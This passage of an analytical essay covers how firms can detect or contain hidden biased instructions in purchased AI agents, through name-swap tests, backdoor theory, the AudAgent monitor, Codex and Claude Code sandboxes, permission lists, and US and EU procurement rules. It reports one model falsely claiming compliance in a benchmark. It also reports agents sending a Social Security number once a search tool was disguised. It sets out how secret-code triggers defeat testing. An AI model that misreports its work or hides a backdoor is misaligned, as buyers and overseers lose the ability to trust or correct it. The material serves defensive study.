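After two in a row it is 57%, and after three it is 96%. These figures assume that honest mistakes are independent, but they often aren't, because a model that misreads delivery terms once may misread them every time. A firm that places ten large orders a year might therefore need several months to become suspicious and longer to be sure.

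The assistant's explanation may not reveal a hidden instruction. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examined 6,743 cases in which agents made recommendations that went against a regulation. In 96% of them, the agent at least mentioned the regulation. In the other 4%, it recommended a supplier without the required certificate and justified the choice on cost, quality or delivery alone. If agents sometimes do this without being told to, a seller can presumably make an agent do it far more often by instructing it to give ordinary commercial reasons.

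A buyer also can't rely on an agent's own account of its work. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a study of rule-breaking during long tasks, found that one version of Gemma falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 violations examined. Two of the other models never did this.

### Swapping the suppliers' names

Paired tests are a better way to tell bias from error. Like an auditor working inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the buyer can send the same request twice, swapping only the suppliers' names on the quotes. Suppose two invented suppliers, Northgate and Delmar, bid for a large order on identical terms, and Delmar pays the agent's seller a commission.

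| | Northgate $60,000, Delmar $64,000 | Northgate $64,000, Delmar $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest assistant recommends | Northgate | Delmar |
| Biased assistant recommends | Delmar | Delmar |

Either answer from the biased assistant might look reasonable alone, but together they are hard to explain.

Because models' answers are somewhat random, the buyer should run many pairs. Suppose the assistant sticks with the same name in ten of 30 pairs. If these were random slips, each would be as likely to favour Northgate as Delmar, and the chance of all ten favouring the same supplier would be $2 \times 0.5^{10}$, or one in 512.

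The pairs have to use real suppliers' names, since a trigger for a real name won't fire on an invented one. But the model may have learned a supplier's reputation in training and prefer that supplier for that reason. The buyer can check by sending the same pairs to the plain model, as Rodriguez and colleagues did with their requests. If the plain model picks the better quote and the assistant doesn't, the configuration is probably the cause.

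Swapping names would not expose the disguised instruction to prefer "proven regional capacity", because that preference depends on a supplier's location. The buyer would have to run more paired tests, swapping only the addresses, then only the delivery records, and so on. This takes patience, but the buyer, unlike a marketplace's reviewer, would know which of its suppliers the preference favours.

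The most useful time to run a pair may be just before a real purchase. When the firm is about to place a $60,000 order, it can submit the order a second time with the names swapped, in a new session that has no authority to buy anything. This test uses the firm's own name, today's date and the actual order size, so it also covers triggers tied to a customer or a date. It takes one extra request. A seller who hosts the assistant might recognise the second request as a copy and adjust the answer to make the pair look consistent, so the firm should reword it or send it from another account.

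### Backdoors that no amount of testing can find

A trigger can also depend on a secret. Suppose Delmar puts a reference code of 12 random letters on its quotes, and the assistant favours any quote with that code. There are about 95 quadrillion possible codes, so a tester who makes up quotes will almost certainly never guess the right one. Testing with Delmar's real quotes would set off the trigger if they had the code, but Delmar could include it only when it badly wanted the order.

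*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a much stronger version of this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on sample applications and finds it accurate, but the company has kept a secret key that lets it change a few digits of any application to get it approved.

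The first construction uses digital signatures, like those NVIDIA puts on its skills. The company adds a signature check to the honest classifier $h$ and treats part of each application as a possible signature $s$ on the rest, $m$:

$$\tilde h(m, s) = \begin{cases} \text{approve} & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature on } m \\ h(m, s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A tester would have to forge a signature to find an application on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient tester can do this, and that the construction works for any training procedure. Seeing some of the altered applications doesn't help anyone produce a new one.

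This backdoor is undetectable only from outside, because someone who inspected the classifier's workings might notice the signature check. The second construction also withstands inspection, but only for certain simple kinds of network. The company trains the network honestly on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. Even a tester who has all the weights and the training data can't efficiently tell the result from a model without the backdoor, assuming certain problems about geometric lattices are hard. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends this kind of guarantee to networks scrambled with a strong cryptographic method, and describes how similar methods could work in language models.

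Neither theorem applies directly to written instructions. The proofs concern someone who builds the classifier and can add an exact calculation to it or choose its random starting numbers. The purchasing assistant's seller only writes text for a model that another company trained. Ordinary prose has no random weights that could hide a backdoor, and a language model may not follow a written rule exactly. An auditor who read the instructions would also notice the rule, because a line about a 12-letter code stands out in a guide to comparing quotes.

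The theorems become more relevant when a configuration contains more than prose. A script can check a digital signature in a few lines of code, so a seller could build the first backdoor into a skill. Testing from outside would be as hopeless as it is for the bank, but reading the script would reveal the backdoor. If the seller supplies its own trained model, even inspecting the model may not reveal a backdoor.

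Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, which disrupts a backdoor if the noise is larger than the changes that activate it. The purchasing firm could do something similar by copying the prices, dates and terms from every quote into a standard table, rounding the prices to the nearest ten dollars, and giving the assistant only the table. A secret code on the original quote would then never reach the assistant. The firm would also have to remove the supplier's name, which was the original trigger, or replace it with a label such as "Supplier A". These steps would prevent most of the bias without detecting any of it, but the assistant could no longer consider a supplier's record unless the firm added that to the table.

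### Checks during use: AudAgent

Agents may also behave differently when they can tell someone is testing them. Monitoring an agent at work avoids this problem and covers the requests that matter to the buyer instead of a sample. But a monitor needs a definite standard to compare the behaviour with.

*AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) uses the agent provider's published privacy policy. Such policies are worth checking. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,286 custom GPTs and the 44,102 parameters they use in calls to outside services. According to Rodriguez and colleagues' summary, the GPTs collect personal data extensively, and their privacy policies very often fail to disclose this properly.

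AudAgent, the monitoring program, first turns the policy into rules that a computer can check. Four language models separately list each type of data the policy covers, how the provider may collect, use and share it, and how long the provider may keep it. AudAgent keeps the types that at least three models found. While the agent works, a program on the user's computer inspects the messages between the agent, its language model and its tools, and labels any personal data. AudAgent then checks whether each item follows the permitted steps. An email address might be acceptable if the user supplied it, the task needs it, and it goes only to a named service within 30 days. If an item departs from the permitted steps, AudAgent raises an alert and can also block the action.

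In one demonstration, a user gave an agent some details about a friend called Bob and asked it to search for more. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed this, but the user had added a rule against sending personal email addresses to outside tools. AudAgent flagged it when the agent put Bob's email address into a web search.

In another experiment, the researchers asked four agents to search the web for the user's US Social Security number, and all four refused. When the researchers disguised the search tool as one for saving files, the agents running on Claude and Gemini went ahead, DeepSeek's warned the user and asked for confirmation, and only GPT-4o's refused. None of the four companies' privacy policies explicitly protected these numbers, so checking the agents against those policies would not have been enough. AudAgent can stop the disclosure because it has a built-in rule against it.

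AudAgent took 3.7 seconds to start, then added between 0.12 and 0.51 seconds to tasks that otherwise took two to four seconds. Its accuracy is a bigger concern. It missed a quarter of the personal data in one set of 100 prompts. In a harder set, it missed nearly half, and about a third of the items it flagged were wrong. An agent may therefore have disclosed personal data even if AudAgent flagged nothing.

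The method also depends on where the agent runs. Zheng and colleagues assume that the program controlling the agent runs on the user's computer, where a monitor can access its messages. If the seller hosts the purchasing assistant, the buyer's monitor can access only what the buyer sends and receives.

With a local copy, AudAgent could alert the firm if the assistant sent a manager's email address to a stranger. If the firm added its own rules, AudAgent might also catch leaked quotes. To catch the biased recommendation, a monitor would need a rule such as "flag any recommendation that isn't the cheapest", and the firm would still have to decide which flagged recommendations had a good reason.

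## Limiting what a hidden configuration can reach: the Codex sandbox

A buyer can limit what an agent does without knowing its instructions. If the purchasing assistant can't open the payroll folder, a hidden instruction to open it will fail. A sandbox restricts the agent's actions, so it works equally well whether the instructions are readable, obfuscated or encrypted.

*Codex サンドボックスの内部* (Bolin, 2026), the Japanese edition of OpenAI's detailed November account, presents the sandbox for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, as part of defence in depth, which uses several protections in case one fails. The foundation is the model's training, and the sandbox limits the damage if the model executes a harmful command anyway. The main argument for this kind of protection, given in *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026), is that it "doesn't depend on any model's judgment".

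### How the operating system enforces the limits

A program can't open a file or connect to a website by itself. It has to ask the computer's operating system, which can refuse. Codex relies on this:

1. The model tells the Codex program on the customer's computer to execute a command.
2. Codex starts the command with reduced permissions.
3. The operating system checks what the command tries to do against those permissions.
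4. Any other program that the command starts is under the same limits.

Wiesen says in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that, by default, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer but write only in the folder where the customer is working. It has no internet access unless the customer turns it on.

Codex enforces its sandbox differently on each operating system. On macOS, it generates a set of rules for Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox. In late 2025, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025), it used the Linux features Landlock to restrict files and seccomp to block network requests. Wiesen also mentions bubblewrap, a Linux program that gives a command its own restricted view of the file system.

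Windows had no suitable sandbox, so OpenAI built its own. A command can write to a file only if both the user account running it and a special identity that exists only for the sandbox have permission. That identity can write to the working folder but not to its `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` subfolders. The last two can hold the agent's settings and skills, so the rule presumably stops an agent from rewriting its own configuration.

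OpenAI's first attempt to block network access on Windows was weaker. It changed settings that programs normally check before they connect. This stopped ordinary tools but relied on each program to follow them, and Wiesen calls the protection "advisory". The current version runs commands under a separate user account, and the Windows firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from that account. The customer must grant administrator permission once, during setup.

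A buyer can likewise ask of any product with a sandbox whether the operating system blocks forbidden actions or the product relies on the program to follow instructions. A system prompt that forbids network access is also only advisory. Wiesen explains the reasons for the final design but reports no tests of it against hostile code.

### Allowed sites and settings the user can't change

Many agents need some network access. A sandbox can provide it through a proxy, a program that handles every connection and refuses any destination the user hasn't approved. Bolin lists a network proxy among the parts of the Codex sandbox. Willison built three prototype sandboxes that work with Codex, Claude Code and a smaller coding agent called Pi. In these, the agent runs as usual and sends its commands to a separate Linux system, which can reach only the folders and sites the user selects. The proxy logs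 the requests.

OpenAI's staff use Codex under a company-wide network policy. According to OpenAI, the policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Web searches must use OpenAI's stored copies of pages, so they don't need to contact the live sites.

Two settings files control the Codex sandbox. An employee can use the first to add a folder where Codex may write. The company uses the second to set limits that employees can't exceed, and it permits only two modes, one that can read files and one that can also write in the workspace. An employee can therefore widen the sandbox a little but can't turn it off. The limits also apply to any settings a seller supplies with the hidden instructions, so the company knows the most those settings could allow without examining them.

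### Identity, credentials and logs

An agent that runs for weeks needs more than a sandbox. For persistent agents like OpenClaw, OpenAI combines the Codex sandbox with automated review of actions, separate identities for agents, monitoring, and trusted services that control the agents from outside.

Suppose the purchasing assistant logs in with the purchasing manager's account. If either of them opens a confidential contract, the log shows the manager's name. If the assistant has its own account, the firm can see which of them opened the contract and can cut off the assistant without locking out the manager.

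The assistant might also need a secret key to use a supplier's price service. Willison's proxy adds the key to the request after it has left the sandbox, so hidden instructions can't make the assistant reveal a key it has never had. They can still make it use the service, so the firm should choose a key that permits as little as possible, such as one that can look up prices but not place orders.

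### What a skill inherits

Most buyers won't change an agent's default permissions, so the defaults matter. A skill usually inherits all of its agent's permissions, including access the user granted months ago for another job. If a firm lets its agent send email and pay invoices, then installs a skill for comparing quotes, it has given the skill's seller a way to do both.

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls agents like OpenClaw "insecure by default" because they combine untrusted input, independent action, add-ons and privileged access in one loop. Any one of these might be manageable alone, but together they let a sentence in a stranger's document, or a line in a purchased skill, trigger an action with the user's full authority.

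Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is more permissive by default than Codex. Its sandbox is off until the user turns it on, according to Claude Code Docs' *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Once on, the sandbox limits where commands can write and starts with no approved sites, but commands can still read most of the computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user excludes those files separately. The sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate rules, so a user who wants to block access to a folder has to do so in both the sandbox settings and those rules.

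Another gap is tool servers, which are programs, often from third parties, that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In Claude Code, an MCP server on the user's computer runs outside the sandbox with the user's full access. The `codex sandbox` command runs other programs under Codex's limits, and Bolin uses an MCP server as the example. If the purchasing assistant came with a tool server for collecting quotes, the firm could use this command to confine the server to the quotes folder and the suppliers' websites, whatever its code did.

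### A permission list for the purchasing assistant

A firm can replace inherited permissions with a list for each skill. For this to work, the program running the agent has to allow only what appears on both lists:

$$P_{\text{effective}} = P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{skill}}$$

Some existing formats let a skill declare the tools it may use, but some programs may ignore the declaration. In some formats, declaring a tool merely lets the skill use it without asking the user, so a seller could write a list that weakens the protection. The buyer should therefore write the list, or at least check it, and can do so without seeing the instructions because the list depends only on the job.

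For the purchasing assistant, it could be this short:

```
Read:         /purchasing/quotes
Write:        /purchasing/recommendations
Network:      none
Tools:        open a quote, save a recommendation
Payment tool: none
Passwords:    none
```

The table shows what would happen if the hidden text told the assistant to do various harmful things.

| Hidden instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| Copy the payroll files | Blocked, because it can't open them |
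| Send the quotes to a rival | Blocked, because it has no network access |
| Place a $60,000 order | Blocked, because it has no payment tool |
| Raise a competitor's price in its quote | Blocked, because it can't write to the quotes folder |
| Leave the cheapest quote out of the comparison | Allowed |
| Recommend the supplier that pays the seller | Allowed |

The first four are among the most serious things a malicious agent could do, and the firm can rule them out in six lines without a key, a proof or the seller's cooperation. This probably achieves more for the effort than any other method for dealing with closed configurations.

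The last two get through because a biased recommendation is ordinary text saved in the right folder. An operating system can determine who wrote a file, where and when, but it can't determine whether a supplier deserved the order. Blocking the payment tool doesn't solve this either, because the same supplier still gets the money if the manager trusts the recommendation and places the order. A sandbox restricts the agent's own actions, but not those of a manager who follows its advice and has the permissions it lacks.

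The list also assumes that the firm runs the assistant on its own computers. If the seller hosts the assistant, the firm can't put limits on the seller's machines and can only control what it gives the assistant. The firm could send only the three quotes and refuse to connect the assistant to its ordering system.

### Certificates for a declared set of tools

A permission list can go out of date without anyone noticing. An agent approved for comparing quotes might gain a web browser through an update, while the other companies it deals with still accept its old credentials. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes certificates that stop working when an agent gains a tool in this way.

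Zhou separates what an agent is able to do from what it chooses to do. Its model, tools and permissions decide the first and change rarely. Conversations and users' requests affect the second and change all the time. The certificate covers only the first. It names the model and includes a hash of the complete tool list:

$$H = \text{SHA-256}\left(\text{canonical}\left(\{(id_i, v_i, h_i, P_i)\}_{i=1}^{n}\right)\right)$$

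For each tool $i$, $id_i$ is its identifier, $v_i$ its version, $h_i$ a hash of its code and $P_i$ its permissions. "Canonical" means that the list is written in a fixed format, so the same tools always give the same hash. When the agent asks for access, the verifier recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools. If the result differs from the hash in the certificate, the verifier refuses access, and a person or organisation has to authorise the new list.

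An agent can also issue certificates to subagents, but never with more authority than its own. This limit would hold even if the customer couldn't read the message that gave the subagent its task.

Checking a certificate took about 97 microseconds. In a more private version, an agent can prove a fact about its certificate, such as the maximum sensitivity of the credentials it may use, without revealing its whole tool list. That check took 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long, but still short compared with the time a model takes to respond. The full system also keeps signed records and checks that the declared model produced the answers. In trials with chains of 5 to 20 agents, it added less than 0.02% to the running time, detected all seven simulated attacks as they happened, and raised no false alarms.

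These results are good evidence that the system is fast and works as designed, but weaker evidence about how it handles determined attackers. An attack that changes the tool list also changes its hash, so detection is almost automatic, as with the prompt check that Nguyen and Husain tested. Three other attacks left the tool list unchanged because they worked through text that entered during a run, for example in a tool's results, and Zhou could only trace them afterwards.

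Zhou hashes the source code of an open tool, but only the public description of a closed one (its name, version, and input and output formats). A seller could change a closed tool's code, leave the description alone and keep a valid certificate. The certificate is therefore weakest for the tools a buyer can't inspect, so the buyer would still need to run them in a sandbox.

The certificate does not cover the line about large orders. The assistant needs no extra tool to favour a supplier, so the certificate would be valid with or without that line.

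### Connections that have to stay open

"No network" in the permission list applies to the commands and tools the assistant runs. The assistant still has to reach a language model, so unless the firm runs the model itself, every quote the assistant reads goes to the model host. This is how Codex normally works, and it doesn't violate the sandbox's rules. The firm should find out who operates the model and whether the seller can see the conversations, which is quite possible if the seller chose the host and pays the bill.

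Approved websites raise a similar difficulty, because a proxy that checks only the destination can't distinguish a request for exchange rates from a message containing a supplier's prices. A short list of approved sites helps, and the firm can examine the log later.

Lovstudio's paid skills have to contact the seller's server at every use, so the one approved destination would belong to the party the buyer is guarding against. A buyer could avoid this by decrypting the text in a connected sandbox that doesn't contain the quotes, then running the assistant in a second sandbox that holds the quotes but can't connect to Lovstudio.

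Data can also leave through the assistant's output, which is meant to give people information they may pass on. Zhou lists an attack in which an agent's answer contains formatting that leaks data when another program displays it. Showing recommendations as plain text removes that particular risk.

Since some connections have to stay open, limiting what the assistant can read is the more dependable control, because it can't leak a payroll file it was never able to open. The default read access in both Codex and Claude Code makes sense for a developer's own coding tool but is too broad for an agent with hidden instructions.

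### What tighter limits cost

Before Codex had a Windows sandbox, Windows users could either approve nearly every command or give Codex full access. Approving commands one at a time is slow, and as Willison points out, people soon approve everything without thinking. A sandbox lets the agent work unattended within set limits, but if those limits are too tight, the user has to keep approving exceptions.

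Wiesen rejected two stronger forms of isolation for this reason. AppContainer, a sandbox built into Windows, suits programs whose exact needs are known in advance, while a coding agent may need almost any tool a developer uses. Windows Sandbox provides a disposable virtual computer, but Codex has to work on the developer's real files, and the home edition of Windows doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

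The purchasing assistant is an easier case because the information it needs is known in advance. But without a network connection, it can't look up exchange rates, a supplier's current stock or new import rules. The firm could have a separate program download these into a folder each morning. This would give the assistant fresh information without its own connection, though the downloaded text could still contain planted instructions.

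Letting the assistant place orders is a harder decision. Suppose the firm lets it order up to $20,000 of parts a day, and the ordering system enforces that cap. The firm would save time on routine purchases, but nobody would read the assistant's recommendations before the money was spent. If a hidden instruction sent every order to a supplier charging 5% too much, the cap would limit the loss to about $950 a day but wouldn't help anyone detect it.

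## Disclosure by contract and law: US federal purchasing and the EU AI Act

A firm that loses $950 a day to a hidden instruction will want its money back, and would rather have known about the instruction before buying the assistant. A very large buyer can make disclosure a condition of sale. The US federal government has begun to do this with language models, and its rules specifically mention system prompts. The European Union (EU) regulates certain uses of AI, whoever the buyer is. Most firms that buy an agent fall outside both sets of rules and get only the terms they can negotiate.

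### What US agencies can ask for

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which lets agencies buy a language model only if it was developed according to two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully and to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

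For that last exception, Trump told the White House budget office to let vendors be transparent about such judgments by disclosing the "system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". A vendor can therefore comply with the second principle by disclosing its system prompt, or it can offer test results instead and keep the prompt private. Disclosure doesn't help with the first principle, because publishing the instruction that causes untrue answers doesn't excuse them.

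On December 11, 2025, the director of the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It separates what agencies must request from what they may request.

| Information | Guidance to agencies |
|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, user guides, a way to report bad answers | Always request |
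| System prompts, especially on handling incomplete or disputed information | Request if the planned use calls for it |
| Content filters, bias tests and benchmark scores | Request if the planned use calls for it |
| System prompts, filters and fine-tuning that a vendor adds to another company's model | Request if the planned use calls for it |
| Model weights and other sensitive technical data | Avoid requiring, where practicable |

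An agent's seller usually adds a configuration to another company's model, so an agency buying the purchasing assistant could ask about the seller's own system prompt. The seller's case for withholding the prompt as sensitive technical data looks weak, because Vought gives model weights as the example of such data and lists prompts among the things an agency may ask for. The seller has a better case for disclosing only a description of the prompt, because Vought asks for "disclosure of additional controls", which could mean either a description or the full text.

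Requests should also relate directly to the two principles. A commission from a supplier is not an ideology, so the agency would have to rely on the truth-seeking principle. It could argue that "Which quote is best?" is a request for analysis and that an assistant which favours a paying supplier isn't objective. This reading is reasonable, though Vought's examples are about disputed facts and political topics.

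The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, or to AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. Hickok (2026) criticises this as weak scrutiny and objects that vendors may evaluate themselves.

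A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract, and under the order it then pays for removing the model. Vought also tells agencies to label the disclosure requirements as material to payment. That label could matter in court, because under the False Claims Act a company that knowingly makes a false statement material to a government payment can owe three times the government's loss. The seller of the purchasing assistant would therefore risk more by lying to an agency about the forty-first line than by lying to a private firm.

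### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, released a first draft of a standard contract clause on language models in March 2026 and a much narrower draft in June. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued the final clause around the end of September as a class deviation, a departure from its regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. The clause took effect on October 19. GSA has not given dates for the formal rulemaking.

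The clause covers agents as well as chatbots if the language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. The law firm Wiley adds in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. A seller therefore couldn't use a standard ban on testing to block tests the clause allows.

Those tests may be the most useful part for a buyer who can't read the configuration. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that the government may run its own automated benchmarks on the system as its users have it, and that the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for this. An agency could submit pairs of quotes with the suppliers' names swapped and be fairly sure it was testing the real assistant rather than a separate demonstration version, which might contain only the forty honest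 lines.

The clause also requires a summary of the actions an agent takes to reach its answer, the sources it retrieves and any access by human reviewers. The contractor must supply this only to the extent that the system does and records these things. GSA warns that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". If an agent's messages to its subagents exist only as ciphertext, as in Codex, the summary could leave out what an agency most wants to know.

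A contractor must report a change within seven days if it materially increases bias, weakens guardrails or makes answers less truthful. The period starts when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may hear about it only after the assistant has recommended several suppliers. The requirement works for honest mistakes, but a seller who adds a biased instruction on purpose is unlikely to report it.

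According to Will, the clause's duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Suppose a large contractor runs the purchasing assistant for an agency and licenses the encrypted instructions from a small seller. If the seller never receives a quote, it may have no duties under the clause. The contractor would have to make best efforts to vet the seller, but would have the same trouble reading the instructions as any other buyer.

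GSA's June draft put companies that adapt a model to a particular use, including through system prompts, in a separate category with its own duties. The draft also exempted contractors from disclosing source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Many sellers would presumably call their prompts trade secrets. GSA dropped the separate categories from the final clause.

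Agencies can still request documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles", even though GSA removed the list of principles from the clause. They can also test for "unsolicited ideological content". In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that this phrase could mean different things to different people. A rule against undisclosed payments from suppliers would be much easier to understand and more useful to an agency buying the purchasing assistant.

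The financial penalty is modest. GSA caps a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a model at 25% of the order's value, so the contractor would pay at most $25,000 on a $100,000 order.

### What Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives buyers no general right to see an agent's instructions. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, and AI that acts as a safety component in certain regulated products. The company that puts such a system on the market under its own name is its provider and has to show that the system meets the rules.

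Providers often build on other companies' work, so Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the "information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art.

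A recruitment company might sell software for screening job applicants that includes a closed skill from another seller. The skill ranks CVs, and one hidden line favours graduates of a training firm that pays the skill's seller a commission. As the provider, the recruitment company has to assess the risks, test accuracy, provide for human oversight and write technical documentation that covers the system's general logic and main design choices.

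The Act doesn't settle whether the seller must show the recruitment company the plaintext. The seller could argue that a test account and an expert's report are enough. The company could answer that it can't describe the logic of a ranking without knowing the ranking instructions. The company seems to have the better argument, because the hidden text determines the result. For a skill that only formats the finished report, the test account and expert's report would probably be enough.

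Article 25(5) of the EU AI Act protects trade secrets and confidential business information, but only in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3, which deal with who takes on a provider's duties. For the agreements in paragraph 4, the protection comes from recital 88 in the Act's introduction, where lawmakers wrote that suppliers should help "without compromising their own intellectual property rights or trade secrets". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital doesn't create a right by itself. Both sides therefore have good reason to specify in the contract who may read the instructions and what that person may pass on.

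Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free, open-source components other than general-purpose models. This does little harm, since the provider can read an open skill. Enforcement against closed suppliers looks weak because the 2024 text doesn't include Article 25(4) among the duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, though it does include the provider's duties. EU countries can set other penalties, but the recruitment company faces more regulatory risk than the seller of the skill.

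### What authorities can obtain

A national authority can demand more than a buyer can. Under Article 21, a provider must give an authority that makes a reasoned request all the information and documentation needed to show that its system complies. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data its developers used to train and test it, as far as the authorities' work requires. They can get source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient.

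These articles don't settle whether a system prompt, which is ordinary writing that works like a program, is documentation or source code. An authority can ask for documentation at the start of an investigation, but the provider can insist that the authority try everything else before getting source code.

The buyer might not see the text in either case, because Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets. An authority that found the line about the training firm could order the provider to correct the system, but a customer who wanted compensation might still have to go to court to get the text.

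High-risk systems must also record events automatically while they run. Providers and the organisations using the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act doesn't expressly require them to contain the instructions. A log could show that the skill ranked an applicant 40th without showing the instruction that caused that ranking. Six months is also a short time to gather statistical evidence of bias, so a company that hires a few people a year would benefit from keeping its logs longer.

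### Which configurations fall under the rules, and when

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but that year EU lawmakers postponed them in a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The postponement also covers Article 25(4) and the logging duties.

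| Purchased configuration | Do the high-risk rules apply? |
|---|---|
| Purchasing assistant that compares companies' quotes | No |
| Skill for ranking job applicants, built into recruitment software | Yes, from December 2027 |
| General office assistant that the buyer decides to use for ranking applicants | Yes, from December 2027, and the buyer may become the provider |
| Skill that only puts CVs into a standard format | Probably not, unless it profiles the applicants |
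| Agent that acts as a safety component of a medical device | Yes, from August 2028, if the device needs outside assessment |

A buyer that changes the purpose of an AI system, such as an office assistant, so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, even if the buyer has never seen the system's instructions. The original provider normally has to cooperate with the buyer, but not if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. A careful seller will include that statement in its terms.

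A configuration sold only as text is probably a component rather than an AI system, since it produces no output until someone combines it with a model. The distinction makes little difference to the recruitment company, because Article 25(4) covers both.

Since August 2025, the Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models to give documentation to those who build on them, which helps the agent's seller more than the buyer. Since August 2026, it has also required providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The purchasing assistant could comply by saying that it is an AI, without disclosing that it favors the supplier that pays the commission.

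A private manufacturer that buys the purchasing assistant therefore gets almost no help from the federal purchasing rules or the EU's high-risk rules. General law on fraud and misrepresentation still applies, so a seller who called the assistant neutral while taking the commission would face legal trouble in most countries if someone discovered it.

### An expert who can keep both sides' secrets

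The firm could ask for a right to audit the assistant through an independent expert who promises not to reveal its instructions. Unlike a marketplace's reviewer, this expert could learn about the firm's business. The firm could give the expert a confidential list of its suppliers and their locations, and the seller could provide the instructions. The expert could then see that "proven regional capacity" fits only one supplier and tell the firm that the assistant has a preference the firm should ask about.

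The audit right has to cover everything that affects the recommendation, including scripts, the servers the assistant contacts and later versions. The expert also needs to confirm, with a hash or a TEE, that the firm is using the text under review. If the seller won't trust any person with the text, a program could audit it privately and replace part of the expert's reading.

Cost is the main obstacle. If the expert charges $300 an hour and needs two eight-hour days, the audit costs $4,800, almost five times the assistant's yearly price of $1,000. No single customer would pay that. If 500 customers shared the cost, each would pay $9.60, but they would have to choose the expert together. If the seller chose and paid the expert, the expert would have the same incentive to be lenient as the pollution auditors in Gujarat. A shared audit would also be less useful, because the expert couldn't study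 every customer's suppliers for $4,800.

The firm should also ask for access to the seller's accounts, because a commission has to reach the seller somehow, even if wording disguises the preference. Lawyers already know the idea from licensing contracts, which often let a patent owner or publisher inspect the other side's sales records to check royalties. A dishonest seller could make the payment harder to find by routing it through another company.

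### Depositing the text

Software buyers sometimes require a seller to put its source code in escrow, which means leaving it with a third party who releases it if the seller goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. A seller of agent instructions could deposit them in the same way and agree that an expert may read them in a dispute.

Deposit preserves evidence of bias but does not prevent it. Without it, a seller who expects a lawsuit can delete the forty-first line and deny that it existed. The seller must deposit every version, together with any key needed to read it, and the contract has to define when the file may be opened. A condition such as "if the assistant keeps the same supplier in more than five of 30 paired tests" is clearer than "on reasonable suspicion", which the parties could dispute, although they would have to agree on how to run the tests.

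The deposit also has to match the text in use. If the seller hosts the assistant, the firm would need a TEE's signed measurement to confirm the match. For a skill that runs on the firm's own computer, the firm can keep the file it received.

### What a warranty is worth

A warranty is a contractual promise that a statement about the product is true, and the seller has to compensate the buyer if it isn't. The seller can give one without revealing any of the agent's instructions, which makes warranties attractive for closed configurations.

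A promise that the assistant "acts in the buyer's interest" would be nearly impossible to enforce, for the reasons that make it nearly impossible to prove mathematically. The firm would do better with two narrower promises:

- If two quotes change places in everything except the supplier's name, the recommendation will follow the better terms in at least 28 of 30 tests.
- Neither the seller nor any related company receives payment from a supplier that the assistant may recommend.

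The firm can test the first promise itself. The second promise concerns the money, not the wording, so it also covers the disguised line about regional capacity.

Suppose the firm makes ten large purchases a year and the assistant steers each to a supplier charging $64,000 instead of $60,000. The firm loses $40,000 a year. If the supplier pays a 2% commission, the seller earns $12,800. Whether the warranty helps depends on three things going right in succession:

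$$\text{expected compensation} = P(\text{discover}) \times P(\text{prove}) \times P(\text{collect}) \times \text{loss}$$

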